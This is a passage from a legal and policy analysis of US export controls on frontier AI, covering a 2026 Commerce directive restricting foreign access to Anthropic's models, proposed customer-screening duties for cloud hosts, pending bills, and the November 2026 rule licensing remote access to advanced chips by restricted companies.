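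The legal grounds are also narrower than the order. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, yet the letter also applied to a programmer in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. Section 4817 fits the letter better because it is not limited to particular countries and allows Commerce to act by informing one person. But it authorizes controls only on exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and it doesn't settle whether logging in to a model is any of those.

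None of this undermines a control on the weights themselves. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export law, and the Harvard essay says that direct access to them probably counts as a release. Commerce would have had a stronger legal position if it had required a license only for copying Fable's weights to a data center abroad or letting a foreign engineer handle them in California. But this narrower rule would not have covered the users Commerce was worried about, because they never receive the weights. Rozenshtein also warns that it could shut out foreign researchers needed to fix the model.

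On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington over its directive limiting foreign access to Anthropic's models. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the directive had cut off Legion's developers in Canada, and that Legion asked the court to set it aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against its enforcement. Legion's main claim was that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic was not a party. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the directive, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export,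 and Commerce has not given up the theory that it is.

Developers disagree with Commerce more about method than about whether a government may stop a release. In its statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process. According to Reddie, though, many developers argue that compliance duties should fall mainly on users and downstream access, because the model itself never leaves the country. Hosts make a similar argument for putting the duty on customers.

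### When the customer is the wrongdoer, or someone steals the weights

The case for putting the duty on the developer assumes that the developer wants to obey the law. A Shanghai company that trains its own model on a rented server in Virginia is both the developer and the host's customer, so the duty would fall on the one party with a reason to evade it. While ECCN 4E091 was in force, a large enough model would have needed a license, but the host was the only company US authorities could easily reach. BIS evidently recognized this problem, because the same rule added a warning sign for American hosts to watch for.

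An honest developer may also have a business partner that passes a copy of the weights to the engineer in Shanghai. The developer can then stop sending updates and sue for breach of contract, but it can't get the copy back. Checking partners before delivery is therefore the most useful thing a developer can do, and it is reasonable to require. Selling only hosted access is safer still, since the developer can close an account.

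Theft is a harder case, because the developer never decided to send anything. The thief exported the weights, and he may be out of reach. The law could instead make the developer responsible for guarding them, and the 2025 rule did a little of this when it attached security conditions to the AIA exception. Those conditions applied only when weights went abroad, so they did not cover theft from a server in California or Virginia. They ended with the rest of the weights control in November 2026.

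A developer that rents machines controls only part of its model's security. It can encrypt the files, limit its own employees' access and choose a careful host, but the host guards the building, hires the administrators and maintains the underlying systems. Penalties on the developer would give it a reason to demand better protection in its contracts. It is unclear how much they would add to the developer's existing incentive, because it already stands to lose a very expensive asset. But that loss does not include the harm a stolen model could do to others, so the developer may still spend less on security than the government would like.

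Once the weights have been stolen, the developer can do almost nothing to stop their use. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all its users in one evening, but an engineer with a stolen copy could have kept running it as long as he had chips, either his own or a cloud provider's.

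## The view that hosts should screen customers and answer for warning signs

Under this view, a cloud host should find out who a customer is before opening an account and notice when what he says about himself does not fit what he is renting. If it notices a mismatch and serves him anyway, it should be held liable. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai steals a developer's model weights but has no chips to run them. He has to rent some, and the host may be the only law-abiding company still dealing with him. It can screen him without having to recognize the stolen file.

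Banks already work roughly this way. A bank has to check who its client is and report payments that look like money laundering, but it does not open the client's letters. Welch and Fist (2024) compared hosts to banks in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* The US government can follow money around the world because so much of it moves in dollars, and they argued that the United States and a few allies hold a similar position in advanced chips. A host can also cut off one customer and keep the rest, which a chip seller cannot do. Commerce banned sales of the best chips to all of China partly because it could not tell who was using them there.

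The case for screening customers is strongest when hosts rent out raw machines, where the customer may hold the only key to its files. The industry's main objection to duties on hosts is that hosts cannot see what customers run. Screening mostly avoids this objection because hosts would check names, owners, payments and the size of the order.

Welch and Fist quoted an earlier article by Fist, which said that American hosts had "no official responsibility for how customers use their services". That was a little too strong, given the weapons restriction in BIS's 2009 opinion. But the opinion did not require hosts to ask about customers' nationality, so a host could lawfully not know it.

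### The proposal of January 2024

The first attempt to change this was a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers while giving little identifying information and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. In January 2021, President Trump ordered Commerce to propose rules that would make IaaS providers verify their foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for reports on large training runs as well. BIS combined the requirements of both orders in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (BIS, 2024).

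Each American provider would have needed a written program for identifying customers. Before opening an account for a foreigner, it would have had to collect a name, address, payment source, email address and telephone number, and it would have had to log the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. It would also have had to identify any individual who owned at least a quarter of a corporate customer or exercised substantial control over it. The provider could have chosen its own methods, as long as they gave it a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. BIS believed that many providers already collected this information, but commenters had told it in 2021 that practice varied and that providers normally required only an email address and a payment method.

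A provider could escape the identification rules, though not the reporting rule, by convincing Commerce that it had a good program against abuse. The text, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces, gives the kinds of warning sign that such a program had to cover:

- suspicious identity documents or personal details
- unusual activity on an account
- notices of possible fraud or abuse from customers, victims or the police

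The provider might contact the customer, watch the account, close it or call the police. It could also decide that no response is warranted.

The reporting rule applied when a provider had "knowledge" of a transaction, by or for a foreign person, that led or might lead to the training of a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks and similar abuse. BIS took its definition of knowledge from the EAR, so awareness of a high probability was enough. In one of its examples, a foreign company signs an agreement to train such a model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one, partly through computing credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model. A run that started out too small to report became reportable if later changes gave the provider reason to believe that the model would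 qualify.

BIS left it to later notices to specify which models qualified. Welch and Fist observed that the definition omitted the computing thresholds in Biden's order and that its only number was "at least tens of billions of parameters". Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, was already that large in 2023, although the definition also required dangerous abilities. Providers would have needed a measure they could apply before training began.

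The provider had 15 days to report the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the model of chip. It also had to describe how the weights would be protected and list certain security breaches over the previous four years. Civil penalties could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. A willful violator could go to prison for up to 20 years.

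These duties did not depend on an export. A provider would have had to report a training run even if the weights stayed in the United States, but would have had nothing to report if a customer only stored or ran a finished model. The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data. The host might therefore have had to report the engineer if he had retrained his stolen model on rented chips to stop it refusing requests, but would only have had to identify him if he had run it unchanged.

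The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, the last stage recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024), an entry in a database of digital regulation. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI training reports. A later White House notice continuing the national emergency behind both orders lists them but marks only Biden's as revoked, so Commerce could probably still finish the customer identification half of the rule.

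### The red flag for hosts in the AI Diffusion Rule

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule brought hosts into the EAR itself by adding a twenty-eighth red flag to the list BIS keeps there. Red flags are circumstances suggesting that a deal may end in a violation. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the new flag, which applied to a host that was going to help train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 for a customer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was outside the United States and the 18 allied countries.

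BIS wrote that such help created a "substantial risk" that the weights would go to a foreign destination that required a license. If nobody obtained the license, the host would have aided and abetted a violation. The host was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the host had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

The law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) that BIS had in mind U.S. hosts that trained a model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and then handed over the weights. Suppose a Brazilian company's California subsidiary trains a large model in Virginia. Delivering the weights to the subsidiary is not an export, but the subsidiary can then send them to São Paulo. The red flag obliged the host to raise the issue of export before that happened.

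National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) reads the flag as a presumption that certain hosting would lead to an unlawful export, which in effect restricted what hosts could provide to companies in China. The flag's wording is milder. A customer could answer the question it raised by saying the model would stay in Virginia, and the flag did not require the host to refuse the work. But the host had no good way to check that answer, and a cautious host might well have turned such customers away if BIS had enforced the rule.

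The flag's design suited the view that hosts should screen but not inspect. The host needed to know who owned its customer and roughly how much computing the customer was buying. An order of ten thousand chips for four months, roughly what the 10^26 threshold implied, would appear on the host's invoices.

The same rule put a firmer condition on hosts in allied countries than on American hosts, which had to ask a question. Companies in allied countries could also buy advanced chips under the AIA exception, but they had to certify that they would not rent the chips to companies from outside the group for training 4E091 models unless BIS authorized it.

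In November 2026 BIS removed ECCN 4E091, so the red flag no longer applies to any customer's model training. The liability that the flag described remains, because it came from the EAR's general ban on aiding violations. A host that knows its customer will send newly trained weights to a company on the Entity List without the required license faces as much legal risk as before. BIS's general guidance on knowing one's customer also remains, and the November 2026 rule relies on it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a chip exporter must treat it as a red flag if a foreign data center will not explain how it checks its customers.

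### The policy statement of May 2025

On the day the Trump administration announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) published a two-page statement on chips used to train AI models. It presented the statement as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. The statement concerns models trained for companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, and it names three acts that may need a license:

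- sending advanced chips to a host, or to anyone else, knowing that the host will use them to train models for such companies
- letting chips that a host abroad already has be used for that training, which counts as a transfer (in-country)
- providing any support or service, as an American, that may assist the training

In each case, the license requirement depends on knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American host that trains a shopping assistant for a Shanghai retailer therefore falls outside the requirement. The individual items mention only training for companies from the listed countries, so they could be misread as requiring a license for all such training.

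A host whose chips have never left Virginia has not exported or transferred them, so only the rule on American support applies to it. BIS applied the same section of the EAR to hosts in its 2009 opinion. The statement is about training, but that section also covers other kinds of support, so running a finished model for a Chinese military-intelligence unit would be risky too.

For warning signs, BIS referred companies to its general list and to separate guidance, published the same day, on transactions and behavior that may point to chip diversion. The statement has no list specific to hosts. BIS added that exporters "may not self-blind" to avoid license requirements. National Law Review's 2025 article notes that the guidance put the extra checking on chip sellers, who were to look harder at hosts when red flags appeared, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had put some of it on the hosts. The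 article also concludes that, without the rule, no US export control would restrict renting out computing power. That is true for most customers but overlooks the license requirement for American support that BIS had just restated.

BIS warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that might support weapons or military intelligence, even if they had broken no rule. For foreign hosts this was a stronger threat than a fine, because a data center in Malaysia, for example, would struggle to buy American chips once listed.

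### Screening by buyers in China

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell some advanced chips to China and Macau, and agreed to consider them case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required the exporter to obtain a description of how the Chinese buyer would check its customers and send it to BIS. The exporter also had to list any intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries.

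The condition was meant to keep out anyone who could not lawfully have bought the chips, such as military users and companies on the Entity List. If the buyer rented out its computing power, the exporter had to verify that no such party would get remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. BIS could impose this condition without revisiting its 2014 opinion on hosted software because it was setting terms for the sale of hardware, as it had done under License Exception APP.

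A company in China does the screening, and the Chinese government may want the barred users to have access. BIS reserved the right to confirm the certifications by any method it thought appropriate, but it would need cooperation in China to inspect a customer list there. The American exporter signs the certification and can be penalized under US law, but what it certifies depends on records that the buyer keeps. The condition gives the exporter a good reason to choose its buyers carefully, but it probably does less to control how the chips are used once they are running.

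### The Cloud Security Act

American hosts that notice something suspicious face legal limits on giving customers' records to the government. On 26 June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, announced the Cloud Security Act to change this. The bill would let hosts voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office.

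Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, said in the release that it would "require" cloud companies to verify the identity of their users, but the rest of the release describes only permission to report. His description better fits an earlier version, the U.S. House draft (2026) that Gottheimer's office prepared in January. That draft would have directed Commerce to make hosts verify their foreign customers. Hosts would also have had to pass on the results to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency when a customer was linked to certain foreign entities. The official title of the bill introduced in June mentions only "exceptions for notifications".

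The *Cloud Security Act* (H.R. 9546; U.S. House, 2026) went to the House Judiciary Committee on 30 June 2026 and had not moved further in July. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to start again.

Permission to report would remove an obstacle, and hosts could hardly object to it, but it is unclear whether they would use it much. A host that reported a customer would have put its suspicions in writing, and could then find it difficult to explain why it kept taking the customer's money. Reporting would also lose it the business and might upset other foreign customers. Banks report suspicious payments because the law requires them to, whereas a voluntary scheme would not penalize a host that preferred not to know what its customers were doing.

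### What the host cannot confirm

Fist thought that a host could learn a lot from its billing records. He wrote that a customer with 20,000 fast chips on a high-speed network is "probably not hosting a fashion blog". But the records don't show what the computing is for. A weather forecaster may rent thousands of chips, and a customer may split one project among several accounts. He accepted that hosts would need more detailed checks to avoid false alarms and missed cases.

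The 2024 proposal required more of hosts than its "knowledge" test suggests. Each year they would have had to describe to Commerce the tools they used to detect large training runs, so waiting for a customer to volunteer the information would not have been enough. They would also have had to report the estimated number of operations and the customer's past security breaches, which a host renting out raw machines normally learns only by asking. The reporting deadline was unclear, because one provision required a report only from a provider with knowledge, but another started the 15 days when the transaction occurred or when the provider learned of it.

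In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (i2Coalition, 2024), a hosting industry trade group argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models. This is sensible for honest customers, and prosecutors could use a false certificate against a dishonest customer within their reach. But a certificate should not protect a host whose own records contradict it. For example, a host has reason to ask again if a customer certifies that it is training a small model and then keeps ten thousand chips busy for four months.

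### Front companies and resellers

A customer who hides its identity can get past screening more easily than one who merely declines to explain itself. Welch and Fist pointed out that anyone rich enough to train a frontier model can also afford forged documents, shell companies and false internet addresses. Some people who commented on the government's plans in 2021 expected identity checks to fail for this reason.

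The proposed ownership test would have caught a simple front company but missed a careful one. Five partners holding 20 percent each would all fall below the 25 percent threshold, and the host would have to work out which of them controlled the company. The test was also designed to identify individuals, so it would work badly for a company owned by a foreign state. Still, a front has to stay convincing for months. It needs a plausible business, a bank account and staff who can discuss a very large contract with the host's salespeople, and it can fail at any of these. Checks also leave records that investigators can use later, even if the front fooled the host.

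A host may sell capacity to a company in Singapore that resells it to the engineer, so the host's records show only the Singapore company. The 2024 proposal would have required American hosts to ensure that foreign resellers ran customer identification programs and to pass on the resellers' reports of training runs. A host that knew a reseller had not fixed a faulty program would have had 30 days to end the relationship. This approach would have used hosts' commercial power over companies that US regulators might not reach, and it is probably the best available. But it depends on the honesty of resellers, who earn more by asking customers fewer questions.

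The proposal also left a gap because BIS interpreted "U.S. IaaS provider" to exclude American companies' foreign subsidiaries, after commenters argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. A German subsidiary running a data center in Frankfurt would not itself have been a covered provider.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A host may compete with its customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, and Fist doubted that a French lab would want its American host recording what kinds of models the lab trained. The 2024 proposal applied to every foreign person, so it covered French customers as well as Chinese ones. Red flag 28 avoided most of this problem by exempting customers from allied countries.

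Commenters also raised European and Californian data protection law. BIS replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. That may be right for a name and payment method, but it is less obvious for details of how a company trains its models. SIIA feared that the proposal would make American cloud companies less competitive abroad. Fist suggested that secure hardware could confirm some properties of a customer's work without revealing its code or data. If reliable, this would help with the secrecy problem.

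Checking customers' identities intrudes on their privacy much less than reporting on their training, and it may do more to protect weights. About 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold a two-terabyte model, with a few more needed for working data, compared with ten thousand chips in the training example. An order that small would not stand out in billing records, so if the engineer rents chips to run his stolen copy, the host's best chance of stopping him is to find out who he is when he opens the account.

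## The view that remote access to computing power should need a license

Supporters of a license requirement want the government to decide whether a company from China or another embargoed country can rent advanced chips. Under customer screening alone, the host makes that decision. With a license requirement, the host's duty would depend on who receives the computing power and how much, and hardly at all on which model the customer runs.

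### Why renting a chip can matter as much as buying one

The leaders of the House committee on competition with China and the sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act argue that renting a chip gives a company the same power as buying it. Supplying Nvidia's best chips to a Shanghai company requires a license, but until November 2026 the company could apparently rent them in Malaysia. It could send its training data there over the internet, train a model and download the weights, which would be no different from weights trained on its own chips in Shanghai.

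A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that companies rented computing power abroad, including in Southeast Asia. As the United States tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. National Law Review links this to data centers built to serve Chinese customers. The link is plausible, but import figures do not separate rented chips from chips that local companies used or smugglers sent on to China.

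Unlike an owner, a company that rents chips cannot resell them, and the host can close its account. Losing access matters most to a company that only runs a finished model, because a company that trains one keeps the weights after the rental ends. The argument for a license is therefore stronger for training, but BIS applied the requirement to both uses, on the grounds that either could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

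### The Remote Access Security Act

The bill, sponsored by the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would let the Commerce Department control remote access under ECRA, the statute behind the EAR. Commerce would still have to write rules to require licenses for it.

The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is. The item could be a chip in Virginia or Frankfurt. The definition covers more than chips, so Commerce might also be able to use it against a foreigner who sends questions to a hosted model, as it tried to do in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

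The definition also contains the words "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", which American law uses for degrees of fault. Negligence, the lowest degree, means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable company would have noticed. Many of the EAR's restrictions on end use apply only to someone with knowledge of the forbidden use. If Commerce adopted the negligence standard, a host that suspected nothing could still be liable because it should have asked more questions.

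The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in mid-January 2026. The Senate also has to pass it, so *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) was premature in treating the vote as a sign that the controls no longer had a geographical limit. WilmerHale noted on 18 November that the bill had not become law. Like the Cloud Security Act, it will lapse if it does not pass by early January 2027.

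Supporters of a stalled bill often try to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House approved its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, and that a Senate vote to begin debate had failed a week earlier, by 50 to 46. Its summary of the House version mentions AI incident reporting and quantum computing but not remote access, though a summary that short could have left it out. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's version, so the two chambers still had much to settle before the end of the year.

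### What the November 2026 rule controls

BIS did not wait for the Senate. The rule it issued in November added section 744.24 to the EAR. The section requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips when three conditions hold:

- The chips are going to a data center that gives remote users more than a set amount of computing power.
- The users are companies with headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or subsidiaries of such companies.
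- The person sending or transferring the chips has knowledge of both facts.

Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as Chinese, wherever its staff work. BIS also expects chip sellers to find out whether anyone in an embargoed country controls a data center's customers. Holland & Knight takes this to mean that control may count as well as ownership, so a Singapore company could fall under the rule if a Shanghai investor controls it without owning most of it.

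Section 744.24 also applies to servers that contain the chips and to related software and technology. Morrison Foerster points out that building the chips into a foreign-made machine does not avoid the license requirement, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply. No license exception is available, and BIS decides applications case by case.

Suppose a host in Frankfurt buys a thousand Nvidia H100 chips to serve German companies. The seller needs no license under section 744.24. A year later, the host rents 800 of them to a Shanghai company. BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer (in-country), even though no chip has moved, so the host needs a license before renting them.

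The rule therefore reaches hosts that never imported anything. A company that took over the Frankfurt data center after the chips arrived would have the same duty as the original buyer. WilmerHale adds that the rule has no exception for data centers run by American companies. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient that it will need one if it later provides that much computing power to restricted companies.

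It is less clear who must apply when several companies run one data center. BIS places the duty on the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". If one firm owns the chips and another signs up the customers, either could fit that description. The firm that accepts the Shanghai company as a customer is the most natural applicant because its decision changes how the chips are used, but the owner of the chips cannot safely assume it has no duty.

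The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. An American host in Malaysia can therefore receive chips more easily than a Malaysian one, but section 744.24 applies to both.

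### The threshold in chips

BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 times 16, or 15,824. National Law Review uses 15,832, which matches the TPP calculated from Nvidia's figure for 8-bit numbers and differs only because of rounding.

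The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual figures, and section 744.24 applies above 12,000,000. On the higher figure for the H100, 757 chips come to 11,984,824 and 758 come to 12,000,656. National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
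| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A restricted company could thus pass the threshold by renting five racks. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a license as a low-volume order. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2025 allowance covered the chips that one customer bought in a year, while the 2026 threshold covers the computing power that restricted companies receive at a data center, regardless of when the chips arrived.

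Whether the threshold is low also depends on what BIS wants to prevent. A company with 757 H100s would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, the training size at which the 2025 rule would have controlled a model's weights. But useful models can take far less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. 757 H100s would provide that many chip-hours in about five months. The threshold therefore rules out training the largest models on rented chips within a reasonable time, but still allows companies to train smaller, useful ones.

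It leaves even more room for running a finished model. About 25 chips of this kind can hold a two-terabyte model, so 757 could hold about 30 copies, or somewhat fewer after allowing for working data.

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, and a digital connection is enough to link them. A host therefore cannot avoid the threshold by putting 400 of the Shanghai company's H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Paris if the two sites are linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that hosts with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. The Shanghai company could still rent 700 H100s from each of two unrelated hosts, and the threshold does not obviously combine the two rentals unless the data centers are linked.

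It is also unclear whether a host that rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese customers should count the chips separately or together. In the preamble, BIS describes the control as covering access for "an entity", which might suggest a separate count for each customer. WilmerHale describes it as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a data center, which suggests a single total. A cautious host would add the two together.

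### Customers who serve restricted companies

A Shanghai company that cannot rent chips itself might hire a Singapore company to train a model for it. BIS anticipated this. Section 744.24 covers access provided "to or for" a restricted company, and BIS explains in the preamble that this can include access by an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which BIS now uses in place of "AI" under an executive order.)

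This is the closest the rule comes to regulating hosted models. If the Singapore company trains a model on a thousand rented H100s and delivers the weights to Shanghai, the host needs a license if it knows of the arrangement. The answer is less clear if the Singapore company keeps the weights and only sells the Shanghai company answers from the model. A lawyer could argue that the Singapore company has provided a service and not a model, much as BIS concluded in 2014 that using software on someone else's server does not export the software. But the rule is meant to stop restricted companies from benefiting from the chips indirectly, which favors reading it broadly enough to require a license here too.

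It is also unclear which computing power counts toward the threshold. Suppose the Singapore company rents 2,000 H100s and sells a chatbot to hundreds of customers, one of them Chinese. If BIS counts only the power that serves the Chinese customer, the total is probably far below the threshold, but if it counts everything the Singapore company rents, that one customer is enough to require a license. The narrower count seems more reasonable, because the other customers' computing is not "for" the Chinese customer. Hosts would still benefit from a clear answer, and they can ask for one in comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

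### Rentals that had already begun

BIS gave existing arrangements 90 days. A data center that was already providing restricted companies with a significant volume of computing power must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 if it wants to continue, or "face future export restrictions". A pending application would not be enough, so the outcome depends partly on how quickly BIS decides.

The penalty is unusual because BIS threatened to limit the host's future supply of chips without saying, in that provision, that the host would be breaking the law. WilmerHale observes that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift or define "significant", although it seems to have had the 12,000,000 threshold in mind. The threat may work better than a fine against a host in Malaysia that needs new American chips every year or two, but it would matter less to a host that plans to buy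 no more.

### The exception for recommender systems

Online stores and social media companies use AI chips to decide which products or videos to show each person. BIS exempted computing power that a data center provides only for a "commercial recommender system", because it does not consider these systems the same threat to national security. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

The definition covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content. WilmerHale notes that it excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt to choose which shoes to show shoppers, but the host would need a license if the same chips also ran an assistant that answered shoppers' questions.

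The exception for recommendation systems weakens one of the best arguments for this kind of control, which is that the host does not need to know what its customers run. For most rentals, the host needs to know only who the customer is and how many chips the customer uses. To use the exception, it also needs to know what the chips are used for, and a host that rents out raw machines may have to rely on the customer's description. The exception probably makes sense commercially, because recommendation is a large and mostly harmless use of AI, but it gives a company that wants to train a language model a reason to describe its work as recommendation.

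### American data centers and hosted weights

Section 744.24 does not cover data centers in the United States, although BIS wrote that the control applies to data centers "wherever located". A chip that stays in the United States has not been exported, and a change in its use is not a transfer (in-country) because, as National Law Review explains, the EAR define that term as a change within a foreign country. BIS also refers to the "foreign data center" in the section's note on customer checks, and describes the problem as "data centers in third countries" in its announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

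The Shanghai company can therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24. Other restrictions still apply, such as those on sanctioned customers and on Americans' support for weapons programs or foreign military intelligence. Treating American data centers more leniently makes some sense, since US investigators can get a court order for their records and shut down an account quickly. But the argument that renting is as good as buying applies equally in Virginia, and the customer can download its weights from there just as easily. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce control these rentals, which is probably the largest practical difference between the bill and the rule.

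A host that stores or runs model weights for unrestricted customers needs no license under section 744.24, however advanced the model. Suppose the California developer in the opening case runs its model on 5,000 advanced chips in Frankfurt and sells access only to German banks. It needs no license under that section because no restricted company receives computing power. Storing a file, even for a Shanghai company, does not count as providing computing power, because storage uses ordinary disks and gives the customer no access to AI chips.

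Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, such a host is subject only to the EAR's older rules, such as those on the Entity List and on illegally exported items. The engineer in Shanghai who stole the weights and rents 30 chips to run them is also far below the threshold. So a control on remote access makes it harder for Chinese companies to train new frontier models but does little to stop anyone from using an existing one.

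### Whether BIS had the power to do this

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, but it has now imposed much of the same control without a new statute. WilmerHale concludes it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

BIS's legal position is strongest for new sales of chips. A license requirement that depends on how the buyer will use an item is an ordinary export control, and BIS already restricted exports for weapons work this way. In 2009, it also confirmed that a computer's export could carry a condition on who might use it remotely. BIS could already stop a seller from supplying chips to a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Malaysia, and it now also stops the seller from supplying a Malaysian host that will let the subsidiary use the same chips.

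The position is weaker for chips already in a foreign data center. If the host in Frankfurt signs up a new customer, the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner, and the host still rents them out. BIS has to argue that the new customer changes the chips' end use. That is a possible reading, since the EAR have long counted a change of end use as a transfer. However, WilmerHale sees the result as regulation of a service that a non-American company provides outside the United States, and BIS wrote in 2009 that the service of providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR.

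BIS's support for the bill does not prove that it lacked the power, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they already have so that it is easier to defend in court. The bill would also have covered American data centers, which the rule does not cover. Still, courts can hold this kind of history against an agency. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court limited the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over power plants partly because Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program. A challenger could make the same argument here, but it would be weaker because the House has approved the bill by a wide margin and the Senate has simply not passed it.

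The announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although ECRA gives the main power over these controls to the Secretary of Commerce. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. That does not make the rule invalid, but it may not help the government if a judge asks whose expert judgment the rule reflects.

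A court may not decide any of this soon. ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge regulations. A host could still argue that BIS had gone beyond ECRA, as Legion LegalTech argued about the order to Anthropic, or raise the point in its defense if BIS tried to penalize it. Few hosts will want to do either while they depend on BIS for licenses to buy chips.

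### Whether some rentals were already illegal

BIS goes further and claims that its existing controls already covered some remote access. In October 2023, it extended its chip controls to sales anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China or another embargoed country. In the preamble to the 2026 rule, which Holland & Knight quotes, BIS states that this control "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments that such a company receives. According to BIS, the control also applied when the company was the buyer, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power.

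Suppose a seller shipped 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian host in 2024, knowing that a Shanghai company would rent 600 of them. On BIS's reading, the seller needed a license. If the host had 20,000 chips and the Shanghai company was going to rent 9,000, the seller would not have needed one under the 2023 control, although section 744.24 would require one today. Unlike the new section, the 50 percent test has no minimum number of chips, so it could also apply to a small host that buys 40 chips mainly to serve one Chinese customer.

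BIS can defend this reading from the wording of the regulation, because a chip can be "for" a company that never takes delivery of it. If a Malaysian firm builds a data center for one Chinese tenant, renting the chips differs from buying them mostly in the paperwork. On this view, the 2009 opinion protects an ordinary cloud company with many customers but not a data center that serves only one company.

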